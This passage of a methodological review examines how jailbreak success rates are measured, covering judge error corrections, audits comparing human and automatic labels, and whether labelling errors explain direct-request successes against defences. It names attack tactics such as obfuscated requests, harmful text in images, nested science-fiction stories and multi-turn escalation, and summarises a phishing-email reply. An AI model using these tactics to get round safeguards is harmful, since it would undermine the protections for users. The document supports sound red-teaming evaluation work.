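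An error in the estimate of a judge's specificity distorts the corrected success rate more when the judge is less accurate. When successes are rare, an error of 2 points in specificity shifts the corrected rate by about 2 points divided by Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The shift is 2.5 points when the index is 0.8 and 20 points when it is 0.1.

Fiedler simulated a comparison of two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. When the judge had an index of 0.3 on the first model's answers and 0.6 on the second's, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave a worse comparison than using the raw labels.

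He found a similar problem with real answers to biology exam questions. One judge had an index of only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In the case study, using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident result in the wrong direction. The questions were unrelated to jailbreaks, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject.

Error rates for single replies also don't apply to whole behaviours. A judge with a specificity of 98% per reply may have only 55% per behaviour after 30 tries, so correcting a per-behaviour rate with the 98% figure would leave most of the inflation in place. *Catching One in Five* has a similar problem, because its sensitivity of about 0.2 measures how often the check detected a type of defect, while the formula requires the sensitivity for individual turns in a conversation. The paper therefore presents its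 corrected rates only as orders of magnitude.

The human labels also have to be independent of the judge. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges may have made people more likely to agree with it. That bias would make the judge look more accurate than it is, and the correction for its errors would be too small.

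### Using several labellers or a few human labels

When several people or judges have labelled the same items but nobody knows the true labels, Dawid–Skene models, proposed in 1979, estimate the true labels and each labeller's error rates together. The calculation can start from the majority vote. It uses those provisional labels to estimate each labeller's sensitivity and specificity, then recalculates the probability that each item is a success, giving more weight to labellers who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

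Estimating the true success rate and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity from success-or-failure labels alone normally requires at least three labellers. Three labellers can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and the frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the true success rate. Two labellers provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

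The basic model also assumes that labellers make errors independently once the true label is fixed. If two automatic judges tend to make the same mistakes and a person disagrees with both, the model may rate the person as unreliable. Unanimous but wrong verdicts, like those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, would distort its estimates. Adding more judges of the same type would make the model more confident in those estimates without correcting them.

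Other methods combine a small number of human labels with a large number of judge labels. One of them, PPI++, starts from the success rate that people find in a random sample. It then adjusts for how the judge's rate in the full set differs from its rate in that sample:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the sample).

The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people find successes in 3% of a sample, while the judge flags 8% of the same sample and 6.6% of the full set. The sample seems to have a slightly higher rate of apparent successes than the full set, so the estimate should come down. It falls to 1.6% with λ = 1 and 2.3% with λ = 0.5. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so an uninformative judge gets little weight.

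A related method, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes under the name of efficient influence function estimator, replaces each verdict with the share of such verdicts that people confirm. If 30% of flagged attempts and 1% of unflagged attempts in the human sample are real successes, and the judge flags 6.6% of the full set, the estimate is

0.066 × 0.30 + 0.934 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9%.

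Successes that the judge missed make up nearly a third of this total, which a review of flagged attempts alone would never find.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction. According to Fiedler's summary, both methods give more precise estimates than the correction, especially when the judge is poor. Neither divides by Youden's index, so a poor judge harms their estimates less. But the human-labelled sample has to come from the attempts whose success rate researchers want to measure. Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind can become biased when the sample differs from the full set, even when Rogan–Gladen remains valid. When comparing tactics, it is safest to draw a separate human-labelled sample for each one.

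### Errors that differ between tactics and models

If a judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for two tactics, the tactic with the higher true success rate also has the higher expected measured rate, although labelling errors shrink the gap. Labelling errors can reverse the expected order if the error rates differ between the tactics.

Suppose plain requests truly succeed 10% of the time and obfuscated requests 5%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 for both. Specificity is 0.98 for plain requests, because most failures are clear refusals, and 0.90 for obfuscated requests, because many failures are garbled. The measured rates are 10.3% for plain requests and 13.8% for obfuscated requests, so the less successful tactic appears more successful.

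A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still produce different measured success rates for them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that attackers can jailbreak exactly half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each model, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and specificity of 0.84 for the first model, and 0.90 and 0.70 for the second. The second model's measured rate is higher because more of the judge's mistakes on it are false positives.

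Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real example from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), who scored the same attack with two automatic judges and got opposite rankings of two models. The attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a set of fixed rules, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge. The two judges may have applied different criteria, but whichever single criterion is used, at least one of them is not a good guide to which model is safer.

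A judge's error rate may also depend on the style of the reply. Chouldechova and colleagues note that measured success in HarmBench fell as models produced longer replies. They suspect that the judge's error rates change with length, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes the answer harmless. If so, a model that writes long replies could look safer than it is.

Nguyen and colleagues show that which of two judges is stricter can depend on the attack method. Their fine-tuned classifier found no successes in 150 cases of an attack based on nested science-fiction stories, while their StrongREJECT-style judge found 56. For translated requests, the classifier found 94 successes and the StrongREJECT-style judge found 4. No single adjustment would therefore bring the two judges into line. Identifying which judge was wrong in which case would require human labels for the individual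 replies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that judges' accuracy on replies to direct requests varied with the model that answered. A specificity for direct requests measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

### When two success rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that the reported rates measure those quantities accurately. Error formulas and human checks help with measurement validity but can't make up for a lack of conceptual coherence.

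Chouldechova and colleagues explain conceptual coherence with a medical example. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better. Larger samples wouldn't help, because the two rates measure different things. To avoid such comparisons in red-teaming, they ask researchers to specify a threat model with three parts: a criterion of success, the range of harmful goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources.

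Chouldechova and colleagues found a failure of this kind in work by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023), who introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack takes a harmful request, generates 392 replies under 49 sampling settings, and picks the most harmful-looking one. The paper reports that it succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older attack, GCG, which got only one reply per request. The extra tries could account for much of the difference, so the two figures don't show that the new attack is better. GCG had produced 500 versions of each request while running, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that testing 392 of those would have been fairer.

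Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when they limited the number of tries. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the science-fiction attack. When each attack was limited to five replies per request, the rewriting attack's rate was 16% and the science-fiction attack's was 66%. The second comparison also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

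If a test contains mild questions about adult content and extreme requests for hate speech, a higher success rate on adult content may only mean that those questions were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues accept comparing success rates between topics when the requests in each topic reflect what people ask a deployed system. The comparison then shows which kind of failure is more common in use, but not which safeguard is weaker against equally difficult requests.

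For a measurement to be valid, the requests must represent the harm that researchers want to study, which the 160 prompts discussed earlier did not. The labels must also match the criterion of success closely enough, with similar errors across the groups being compared. Using the same judge and procedure for every group doesn't guarantee validity, and it isn't always necessary. For example, comparing toxic speech in English and French requires one definition but a different test for each language.

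A fair comparison of direct requests with another tactic would test both on the same behaviours, with the same success criterion and the same number of tries or amount of time. People would label a random sample of successes and failures for each tactic, and the researchers would report sensitivity and specificity separately. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers often can't repair a comparison afterwards unless they kept detailed records of the individual attempts.

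These conditions apply only to comparisons of rates. A red team needs only one confirmed success to show that a plain request can jailbreak a particular model.

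## What audits of jailbreak labels have found

Most audits of jailbreak labels test automatic judges against human labels, so they reveal little about how often the human labels are wrong. For the AI Security Leaderboard, however, Timm and colleagues asked reviewers to recheck every label on which people and the judge disagreed. The reviewers overturned 16 of the 260 successes that people had recorded, including all five against GPT-5.5.

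### Three kinds of evidence

When a judge and a person label the same reply differently, either may be wrong, or they may be using different definitions of success. The comparison can't show which. Researchers usually assume that the person is right and count each difference as a false positive or false negative by the judge.

Independent labels from two people provide evidence about human error. If both apply the same definition, at least one is wrong whenever they differ. If they differ on a share d of the replies, their average error rate is at least d/2. It can be much higher, because mistakes that both make don't show up as differences.

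A person can also label the same replies twice, some time apart. Changed verdicts suggest haste or indecision, and the same d/2 minimum applies. But this test detects only errors that change between rounds, because someone who is always too lenient will look consistent.

Agreement between two labellers is easy to confuse with one labeller's consistency because both are reported with the same statistics. Timm and colleagues report a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80, as does *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026). The leaderboard's kappa measures agreement between two red-teamers who labelled the same 120 replies. Given the leaderboard's share of successes, it corresponds to raw agreement of about 90%, so the average error rate is at least 5%. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one person labelled 124 replies twice and gave 115 of them (93%) the same label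 both times, so the average error rate is at least 3.6%. Only the leaderboard's kappa helps predict whether another careful reader would accept the labels.

### Successes counted by judges and by people

Three of the 2026 audits compared a judge's labels with new human labels, and another used existing data sets. Except on the leaderboard, the researchers or the makers of the data set favoured replies that were hard to label. Several of the counts below are calculated from published percentages.

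| Study | Replies and how they were chosen | Who labelled them | Successes according to the judge | Successes according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | 618, mostly ones the judge found difficult | One of the authors | 402 | 494 |
| Timm and colleagues | 600, of which 400 were balanced by the judge's verdict | Five red-teamers, one per reply | 196 | 260, or 246 after review |
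| Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* | 250, with extra borderline cases | One annotator | 137 | 143 |
| Mu, on JailMeter-Eva | 330, with refusals removed | The makers of the data set | 77 with JADES, 85 with JailbreakBench | 73 |

People counted more jailbreak successes than the automatic judge did in the three audits with fresh labels, but fewer than either judge shown for JailMeter-Eva. Automatic judges therefore don't always err in the same direction. The JailMeter-Eva labels count a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is complete, which is a stricter rule than most judges apply.

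### The study of layered safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied whether several safeguards around one model tend to fail on the same harmful requests. Their main target was Vicuna 7B, a small open model. A language model with a scoring rubric judged each distinct reply five times, and the majority verdict became the label.

The human check covered 341 replies on which the five verdicts were split, 197 that the judge had declined to score, and 80 chosen at random from those with a unanimous verdict. A second judge from another developer had already scored the 197. One author then labelled all 618 replies, seeing only the request and the reply.

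If this person's labels are correct, the automatic labels had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69. The person agreed with 342 of the 402 automatic successes, and the automatic labels missed 152 of the 494 successes the person found. Overall, the automatic labels understated attack success on this sample.

The precision overstates how well the automatic labels matched the person's. The person called 80% of the replies successes, so a judge that accepted everything would have had a precision of 0.80. The automatic labels accepted 60 of the 124 replies that the person rejected. Raw agreement over the whole sample was 66%, and kappa was only about 0.16.

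Agreement was lowest on the split replies, at 56% with a kappa of 0.01, so the majority verdict was almost useless for predicting this person's decision on them. Similarly, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that one of its four judges was 54% accurate.

The difficult replies make up 87% of the sample, so neither the precision nor the recall applies to the study as a whole. The 80 replies that got the same verdict from the judge all five times are more typical, although Alotaibi and Ahmed chose equal numbers of successes and failures. The person still disagreed with the judge's verdict on 17 of them, or 21%.

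Alotaibi and Ahmed then put the human labels into their results for the main attack, which changed 153 of 2,400 labels to success and 60 to failure. Attack success rose by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard. They still found that the failures of any two safeguards overlapped no more than the unprotected model's failures did across two runs of the same attack, which was their main conclusion.

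That test replaced labels only for the 584 results whose replies the person had read. The other 1,816 kept their unanimous automatic labels, but the small random sample suggests that a person would change a fair number of those too. The effect on attack success could be larger or smaller than 6 points, depending on which way those labels changed.

With only one annotator, it is hard to tell how many of the differences between the human and automatic labels come from errors by the judges. The annotator's carelessness explains few of the 212 differences. If the changed verdicts on the 124 repeated replies were independent slips, the annotator slipped on about 4% of replies in each pass, which would be about 23 of the 618 labels. Most of the differences must come from errors by the judges, consistent leniency by the annotator, or different ideas of what counts as success. A second annotator's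 labels would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Judges that refuse to judge

The 197 unscored replies were part of a wider problem. On 240 of 8,003 replies, the main judge produced a refusal instead of a score. Language models that score jailbreaks have usually had safety training, so a harmful reply can trigger a refusal.

These refusals occurred mostly where attacks had worked, since the second judge labeled 167 of the 240 replies as successes. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted each refusal as a failed jailbreak, as a simple program might, they would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points for most of the safeguards. This mistake is easy to overlook because the missing scores would look like failures in the final table.

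Mu avoided the problem by using a judge model without refusal training. A research team that keeps a standard model can count how often it refuses to grade a reply and send those replies to a person.

### The image-jailbreak study

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues studied attacks that write a harmful request inside an image. Their human check covered four versions of the image. One filled the canvas with the request, and another shrank the request and added padding. The other two surrounded the request with random photographs or with pictures related to it.

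One annotator labelled 250 replies, with extra cases on either side of the judge's threshold for success, and agreed with the judge on 80% of them (kappa 0.594). Kappa varied by image type, from 0.496 for related pictures to 0.679 for the plain written request. Each type had only about 60 replies, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

The judge and the annotator disagreed on 50 replies. The annotator accepted 28 as successes that the judge had rejected and rejected 22 that the judge had accepted, so their totals differed by only six. Human labels raised the success rate by 7.2 points for the plain request, 1.6 for padding and 3.4 for related pictures, but lowered it by 3.4 for random photographs.

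Chen and colleagues say they weighted these shifts to correct for the oversampling of borderline cases, but the shifts match the unweighted differences in the 250 labelled replies to within rounding. Either the weights happened to make no difference or the paper reports the unweighted figures. Proper weighting would probably make the shifts smaller, because replies far from the threshold seldom change category.

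The paper concludes that no headline ordering reversed. The results for Gemma 3 4B, the model on which the image type mattered most, allow a rough check. In a single run, the judge put the success rate at 29% for the plain request, 46% with padding, 64% with random photographs and 60% with related pictures. Adding the shifts gives about 36%, 48%, 61% and 63%. The last two change places, but they were already close and the paper's main claims don't depend on their order. More importantly, the gap between the plain and padded versions shrinks from 17 points to about 11.

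The conclusion that judge error did not depend on image type is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. For the plain request, the 7.2-point shift has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a real difference in judge error between image types could go unnoticed in samples this small.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues labelled 600 jailbreak attempts. They took 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models that attackers broke most often, and balanced these between apparent successes and failures. The other 200 were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on which attacks rarely worked.

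The final agreement between the automatic verdicts and the human labels was 89.0%. The random sample raises this figure because nearly all of its replies were failures and the verdicts matched the labels on 198 of 200. Agreement was 84% on the 400 replies from Grok and Gemini.

Most of the judge's errors were missed jailbreaks. It missed 20 of the 60 human-labelled jailbreaks in biology (33%) and 11% of those in cyberattacks. A reply counts as a jailbreak only if it passes three separate automatic checks, so a real jailbreak that fails any one of them goes uncounted. Timm and colleagues therefore warn that there may be more jailbreaks than they report.

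False positives were uncommon. The judge wrongly accepted 4.6% of failures from Gemini, 3.0% from Grok, 2.0% from GPT-5.5 and none from Claude. These estimates come from about 70 to 100 failures per model, and the 95% interval for Gemini runs up to 11.2%. The false positive rate was 7.6% for chemistry and under 3% in every other subject area.

The judge had no false positives on biology, but people found only 20 failures among the biology replies, so its true false-positive rate there could be as high as 16%.

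### Six judges on the same labels

Mu ran six published judging methods on JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva. Five of them need a general language model, and Mu used the same one for all five. The sixth, from HarmBench, has its own trained classifier.

JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, came closest to the human labels. It matched 92.3% of them on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came next, at 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench, which uses a model to give one overall verdict, matched 85.5% of the human labels on JailMeter-Eva, but only 64.7% of the responses it labeled successful had the same human label.

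The JADES judge and the JailbreakQR data set come from one team, and the JailMeter judge and the JailMeter-Eva data set come from another. Mu points out that a judge and a data set from the same team may reflect the same assumptions about what a jailbreak is. JADES also did best on JailMeter-Eva, so shared assumptions can't fully explain its lead.

The choice of language model can matter more than the method. Huang and colleagues had earlier tested StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini on JailMeter-Eva, where it found only 26% of the human-labelled successes. Mu's figures imply that the same rubric found 89% with a different model. Huang and colleagues blamed the low figure on abstract criteria that made the judge too cautious. Mu's result suggests that much of the problem was how GPT-4o mini applied the criteria, although other settings also differed.

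Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the JailbreakRadar judge accepted about 305 of the 330 replies, while people accepted 73. According to Mu, a reply meets the judge's criteria if it is relevant, adds something, and either gives any of the requested information or states a willingness to help. The human labels followed a much stricter rule, so many of the 233 apparent false positives could be correct under the judge's own rule.

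These agreement rates don't measure human error, because when a judge agrees with 95% of the labels, either the judge or the human label may be wrong in each of the remaining cases.

### An older comparison with inconsistent figures

In 2024, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied images) compared six judges with the majority vote of three graduate students. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the students most often, at 88%, but missed 47% of the successful jailbreaks. Chen's team chose it for a study of 574,577 replies, partly because of its high agreement with the students.

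The printed figures can't all be right. GPT-4 had a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 7%, so it must have agreed with the students on between 90% and 93% of the replies, but the paper gives 78%. The chosen classifier's error rates fit its 88% agreement only if about one reply in eight was a success, whereas the figures for the other four judges imply about two in five.

If the two-in-five figure is correct, GPT-4 agreed with the students on about 91% of replies and the HarmBench classifier on about 77%. The team may have chosen a much less accurate judge for its main study, although it also preferred the classifier because it was free and would not change. Missing nearly half of the successes would make the models look considerably safer than they did under the students' labels.

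### Relabelling only the disagreements

On the leaderboard, people and the judge initially agreed on 516 of 600 replies, or 86.0%. Reviewers then relabelled the 84 disputed replies without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 of the human labels. This raised agreement to 534 of 600, the published 89.0%.

The reviewers saw only replies on which the judge and the human label disagreed. Because there are only two possible labels, changing the human label on one of these replies always brings it into line with the judge. The review therefore could not have lowered agreement or raised the judge's error rates. The judge's false-negative rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6% and its false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3%. Blinding the reviewers protects each verdict from bias but doesn't remove the bias from showing them only disputed replies.

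If reviewers had also checked the other 516 replies and changed 18 labels (3.5%), agreement would have fallen back to 86.0%, cancelling the gain. They might well have changed more, since the two red-teamers who labelled the same 120 replies differed on about 10%, which would be about 59 of 600. If a full second pass had changed 59 labels, 41 of them would have been on replies where people and the judge had agreed, and agreement would have ended at about 82%.

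The 82% figure would underrate the judge, since some of those 41 changes would replace a correct label with a wrong one. But it shows that the 3-point improvement depends on which cases the reviewers looked at. The published 89.0% is a favourable estimate. The original 86.0% is easier to compare with other audits, in which people label each reply once.

Starting with the disputed replies makes sense because each hour of review corrects more mistakes. Reviewers changed 21% of those labels, compared with the roughly 8% that the calculation implies for the rest. Adding a random sample of agreed replies would keep most of that advantage and make it possible to estimate the errors that people and the judge share. It would also stop reviewers from assuming that every reply they see is a difficult case.

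Alotaibi and Ahmed included such a sample by adding the 80 unanimous replies. They also chose their replies before the person had labelled any, so the human labels could be evidence for or against the judge.

### Human success labels that reviewers overturned

Of the 18 labels that changed on the leaderboard, 16 went from success to failure and two went from failure to success. This lowered the number of successes from 260 to 246, so people had slightly overcounted them in the first pass.

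Reviewers overturned disputed successes and disputed failures at similar rates, rejecting 16 of 74 successes (22%) and 2 of 10 failures (20%). Most of the overturned labels were successes because most of the disputed labels were successes. When a person had labeled an attempt a success and the judge hadn't, reviewers sided with the person in 58 of 74 cases, which suggests that the judge was wrong in most of those disputes.

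The reversals were unevenly spread across models.

| Model | Human success labels in the first pass | Overturned | Share of success labels overturned | Share of final failures first labelled as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 163 | 3 | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 8 | 9% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |

People mistook a similar share of failures for successes on Grok and GPT-5.5. This hardly mattered on Grok because it had so many real successes, but on GPT-5.5 no successes remained after reviewers corrected the mistakes. These human labels show the effect of rare successes described in the previous section.

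Of 100 GPT-5.5 replies, five were labeled successful jailbreaks in the first pass, and the judge flagged two others. Reviewers concluded that none of the seven was a success. Zero successes in 100 replies is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

The five reversals on GPT-5.5 are unlikely to be due to chance. On Grok and Gemini, reviewers overturned 11 of 69 disputed successes, or 16%. At that rate, the chance of overturning all five GPT-5.5 labels would have been about one in 10,000. A much more likely explanation is that claimed successes are wrong more often against well-defended models than against weak ones.

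The shares of failures mistaken for successes are probably too low, because reviewers did not recheck the 186 replies that both the person and the judge had called successes. But the reviewers may have been wrong in some of their 16 reversals, particularly on borderline replies.

Red-teamers' subject knowledge doesn't fully explain where the reversals occurred. Eight of the 16 concerned radiological and nuclear threats, five explosives, two chemistry and one biology. None concerned cyberattacks, the area they are likely to know best. But if lack of knowledge were the main cause, biology should have had more than one reversal among its 21 disputed successes.

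Few reversals can also mean that neither person could recognise a mistake. The labellers were specialists in red-teaming, not in biology or chemistry. For technical requests, their instructions were to judge whether a reply was specific enough for a subject expert to check; the content did not have to be correct. A chemist who tested the details could therefore reject replies that both red-teamers had reasonably accepted under those instructions.

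Many red-teaming exercises could supply more evidence of this kind. When reviewers check the jailbreaks that red-teamers claim, the rejection rate measures how often one trained person overrules another. This rate would be most informative if reported with the number of claims for each model, since rejections should be more common where real successes are rare.

A rejection by an automatic judge, such as GPT-4o in the Scale AI study, is weaker evidence that a human label is wrong. On the leaderboard, the judge rejected many replies that people had accepted, and reviewers found that the people were right in more than three quarters of those cases.

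## Whether labelling error can explain the direct-request result

Wrong success labels could explain some of the direct-request successes in the Scale AI study, and perhaps a large share of those against RR, the defence that people broke least often. They are very unlikely to explain all of them. Nobody has measured the labels' error rate, so this argument rests mostly on calculations from the study's published percentages.

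### GPT-4o's final check

A jailbreak that people had approved counted as a success only if GPT-4o also approved it. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o accepted 88.4% of the approved jailbreaks on RR, 88.7% on LAT, 94.3% on DERTA and 91.3% on CYGNET. Dividing the published success rates by these shares gives rates of about 58%, 85%, 93% and 77% for human verdicts alone. By the same calculation, GPT-4o removed about 68 of 753 approved jailbreaks. These estimates assume one approved conversation per behaviour, which may not be quite right, because on three of the four defences no whole number of conversations gives exactly the published percentage.

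Li and colleagues call the published rates a conservative lower bound because a final filter can only remove successes. The published rates are certainly lower than those the human reviewers would have reported, but they are a lower bound on the true rates only if the real successes that the labelling process missed outnumber the false ones it kept.

Whether that holds depends on how well GPT-4o catches reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers approve 100 jailbreaks, 20 of them wrongly, and GPT-4o accepts 95% of the 80 real ones. If it rejects 90% of the false ones, 78 remain, slightly fewer than the true number. If it makes many of the same mistakes as the reviewers and rejects only half of the false ones, 86 remain, and the filtered rate is still too high. GPT-4o used the same written criteria as the reviewers, so both could easily have accepted a fluent answer that leaves out the essential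 step as a successful jailbreak.

GPT-4o and human reviewers miss partly different errors. On the automated attacks, GPT-4o often accepted partial answers, harmful replies unrelated to the behaviour, and replies that only repeated the text supplied with the task. People caught these mistakes. But a reviewer had already approved every human jailbreak that reached GPT-4o, so any wrongly counted as successful were the kind that people tend to miss.

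The filter was also more likely to pass a false success in a long conversation than in a short direct request, because one flagged reply was enough to pass the whole conversation. If GPT-4o wrongly flags 20% of harmless replies, and these errors are independent, a false success with one reply has a 20% chance of passing. With five replies, about the average for the released conversations, the chance is 67%.

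Li and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's rejections as real jailbreaks that it failed to recognise, but some could equally be the reviewers' mistakes. Rejections were most common on RR, which tended to produce gibberish, and on LAT, which often cut off a harmful answer partway. Such replies could confuse an automatic judge or lead a red-teamer to count an incomplete answer as a success. On the AI Security Leaderboard, reviewers agreed with the judge in 22% of the cases where it had rejected a person's claim of success. At that rate, about 15 of the 68 rejected jailbreaks would be human errors and the rest real successes.

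### Errors needed to erase the lead over automated attacks

The table, calculated from the published rates, shows how many human successes would have to be mislabelled to erase people's lead over the six automated attacks combined.

| Defence | False successes needed | Share of accepted successes | Share of real failures wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 104 of 124 | 84% | 47% |
| LAT | 157 of 181 | 87% | 73% |
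| DERTA | 47 of 211 | 22% | 62% |

Although 22% is not an absurd error rate for claimed jailbreaks, the DERTA result seems less fragile than that figure suggests, because false successes can only come from behaviours that the red-teamers actually failed to break. If the true number of broken behaviours on DERTA were 164, the same as for the automated attacks, the red-teamers would have failed on 76, and 47 of those would have been wrongly labelled as successes.

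On the leaderboard, red-teamers initially mislabelled at most 9% of the failures on any model as successes. Those figures are for single replies, and a red-teamer with half an hour can pick the most convincing of many, so the error rate per behaviour could well be higher. But an error rate of 62% would still be hard to believe after a second person and GPT-4o had checked the claims. GPT-4o rejected only about 13 approved jailbreaks on DERTA, so if 60 were false, it caught about 13 of them, or fewer if it also rejected real ones.

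CYGNET has no row because its automated results come from the developers' own tests.

In the separate exercise on dangerous biology, people answered 22 of 43 questions, and the percentages imply 11 for the combined automated attacks. Half of the human successes would have to be mislabelled to erase that lead. The labels were probably less subjective in this exercise. According to the ChatGPT 5.1 checks that Wang and colleagues reprint, a human grader compared each answer with a reference answer and accepted it only if it included all of the reference's content.

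### Missed successes among the automated attacks

The lead would also shrink if the automated attacks had succeeded more often than the study reports. The study tested six attacks against three defences on 240 behaviours, with one reply for each combination, or 4,320 replies in total. GPT-4o flagged 464 of them. People then read 100 of the unflagged replies and found none harmful, which Li and colleagues report as a false-negative rate of zero.

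Finding no harmful replies in a sample of 100 unflagged ones is compatible with up to about 3% of the 3,856 unflagged replies, or 116, being harmful. Even if all 464 flagged replies were harmful, GPT-4o could then have caught as few as 80% of the harmful replies. The check therefore only weakly supports the team's description of GPT-4o's recall as very strong.

Misses at that rate would not change the overall picture if they were spread evenly. A behaviour that had withstood all six attacks would have a

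1 − 0.97^6 ≈ 17%

chance of containing at least one missed success. The combined automated rate would rise from 8% to 24% on RR, from 10% to 25% on LAT and from 68% to 74% on DERTA. People would still lead by 28, 50 and 14 percentage points.

The evidence against labelling error is again weakest for DERTA. If the sample was proportional, only about 27 of the 100 sampled replies came from DERTA, and finding no misses in 27 replies is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 11%. At that rate, the automated attacks would have broken about 202 behaviours on DERTA, only nine fewer than people did. The sample was too small to rule this out, though nothing suggests that the miss rate was that high.

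The published automated rates may also be too high. Converted into counts, the successes in the results table for all six attacks and three defences add up to exactly 464, the number of replies GPT-4o flagged before human review. Li and colleagues write that they counted a reply only if a person agreed with GPT-4o, and that people often disagreed, so the total after review should be well below 464. The table may therefore show the results before review, in which case the real lead is larger than the published one. Alternatively, 464 may be the number left after review, and the appendix describes it loosely.

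### How errors could fall on direct requests

The overall result can survive many wrong labels that would ruin a small category. Suppose direct requests make up 10% of the 685 successes, or about 69, and 5% of all successes, or about 34, are false. If the errors are spread evenly, about three of the direct-request successes are false. If they are all in that category, half of it is false. In general,

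false share among direct requests = f × c / d,

where f is the false share of all successes, c is the share of false successes that carry the "Direct Request" label, and d is the share of all successes that carry it. With f = 5% and d = 10%, the result is 5% for c = 10%, 15% for c = 30% and 50% for c = 100%.

False successes probably make up a larger share of labelled successes for tactics that rarely work. Suppose labellers recognise 90% of true successes and wrongly accept 1% of failures, and direct requests really work as often as ZeroShot, the simplest automated attack in the study. About 39% of the labelled direct-request successes on RR would then be false, as would 22% on LAT and 5% on DERTA. For a tactic that works half the time, the share would be about 1%.

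Other features of direct requests make them easier to label than most tactics. Many failures end in a flat refusal. When a request succeeds, the reviewer can compare one answer with one request, whereas a gradual conversation may spread the harmful content over several replies. The stricter filter for short conversations also helps. The assumed 1% could therefore be too high for direct requests, at least for those that took only one or two messages.

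The claim that direct requests worked on every defence is most vulnerable to labelling error on RR. If direct requests made up 5% of the 124 successes there, six wrong labels could account for all of them. The red-teamers also commented much less favourably on direct requests against RR than against CYGNET and DERTA. Although people can misjudge whether an answer is complete, they are unlikely to misremember whether a model kept refusing.

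### A borderline example

The reply in the paper's phishing-email example of a direct request shows that labelling can be a close call. It begins with a meaningless string of letters run into the words "Banking advise", followed by a header about a comparative analysis report. A fairly ordinary scam email follows, which warns of suspicious activity and asks the customer to confirm login details, with placeholders for the account digits, the link and the name of the bank.

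This is a success by the HarmBench criteria, which the reviewers used, because the model clearly tried to write the email and the result is recognisable. The label is therefore defensible, but a stricter labeller could reject it because nobody could send the email without deleting the opening and filling in the blanks. On the StrongREJECT scale, a one-point difference in the specificity score could decide the verdict.

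The garbled text resembles the gibberish that red-teamers described on RR, although Li and colleagues don't name the defence that produced it. If many of the direct-request successes on RR contain similar text, the tactic's apparent success there depends heavily on how readily reviewers accepted garbled answers.

Damaged answers also occur outside direct requests. In the paper's example of a gradual conversation, about a romance scam, the requested script breaks off into a line about a Hong Kong travel committee. The model then supplies responses to a victim's objections, one of which is a refusal to help. That conversation arguably fulfils less of the requested behaviour than the phishing email does. Two examples can't establish a rate, but they give no reason to think that doubtful labels are concentrated among direct requests.

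### Explanations that need no false successes

Weak defences explain part of the result, mainly on DERTA. If red-teamers had opened with a plain request on every behaviour, and it had worked as often as ZeroShot, it would have produced about 39 successes on DERTA (18% of the human successes), nine on LAT (5%) and four on RR (3%), even with no labelling errors. One red-teamer found LAT only slightly harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, though others rated it among the strongest models they had tested. Li and colleagues did not run the same human attacks on the undefended model, so it is hard to tell how much protection the defences added.

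Retries can raise these numbers a lot. ZeroShot's average success rate on LAT is 3.8%, and at that rate ten tries would succeed at least once up to 32% of the time. Retries probably matter most on DERTA and CYGNET, where a refusal did not end the conversation.

Earlier turns can also make a model more likely to answer a plain request. A red-teamer on CYGNET found it more willing to discuss harmful material once it had already done so on its own terms. On LAT, however, an early refusal could make later ones more likely. *Speak Easy*, a study of simple attacks that ordinary users could carry out, reports that adding several steps and several languages to direct requests and existing jailbreaks raised success by about 32 percentage points on average. This fits the explanation, but the figure combines the effects of the extra steps and the languages.

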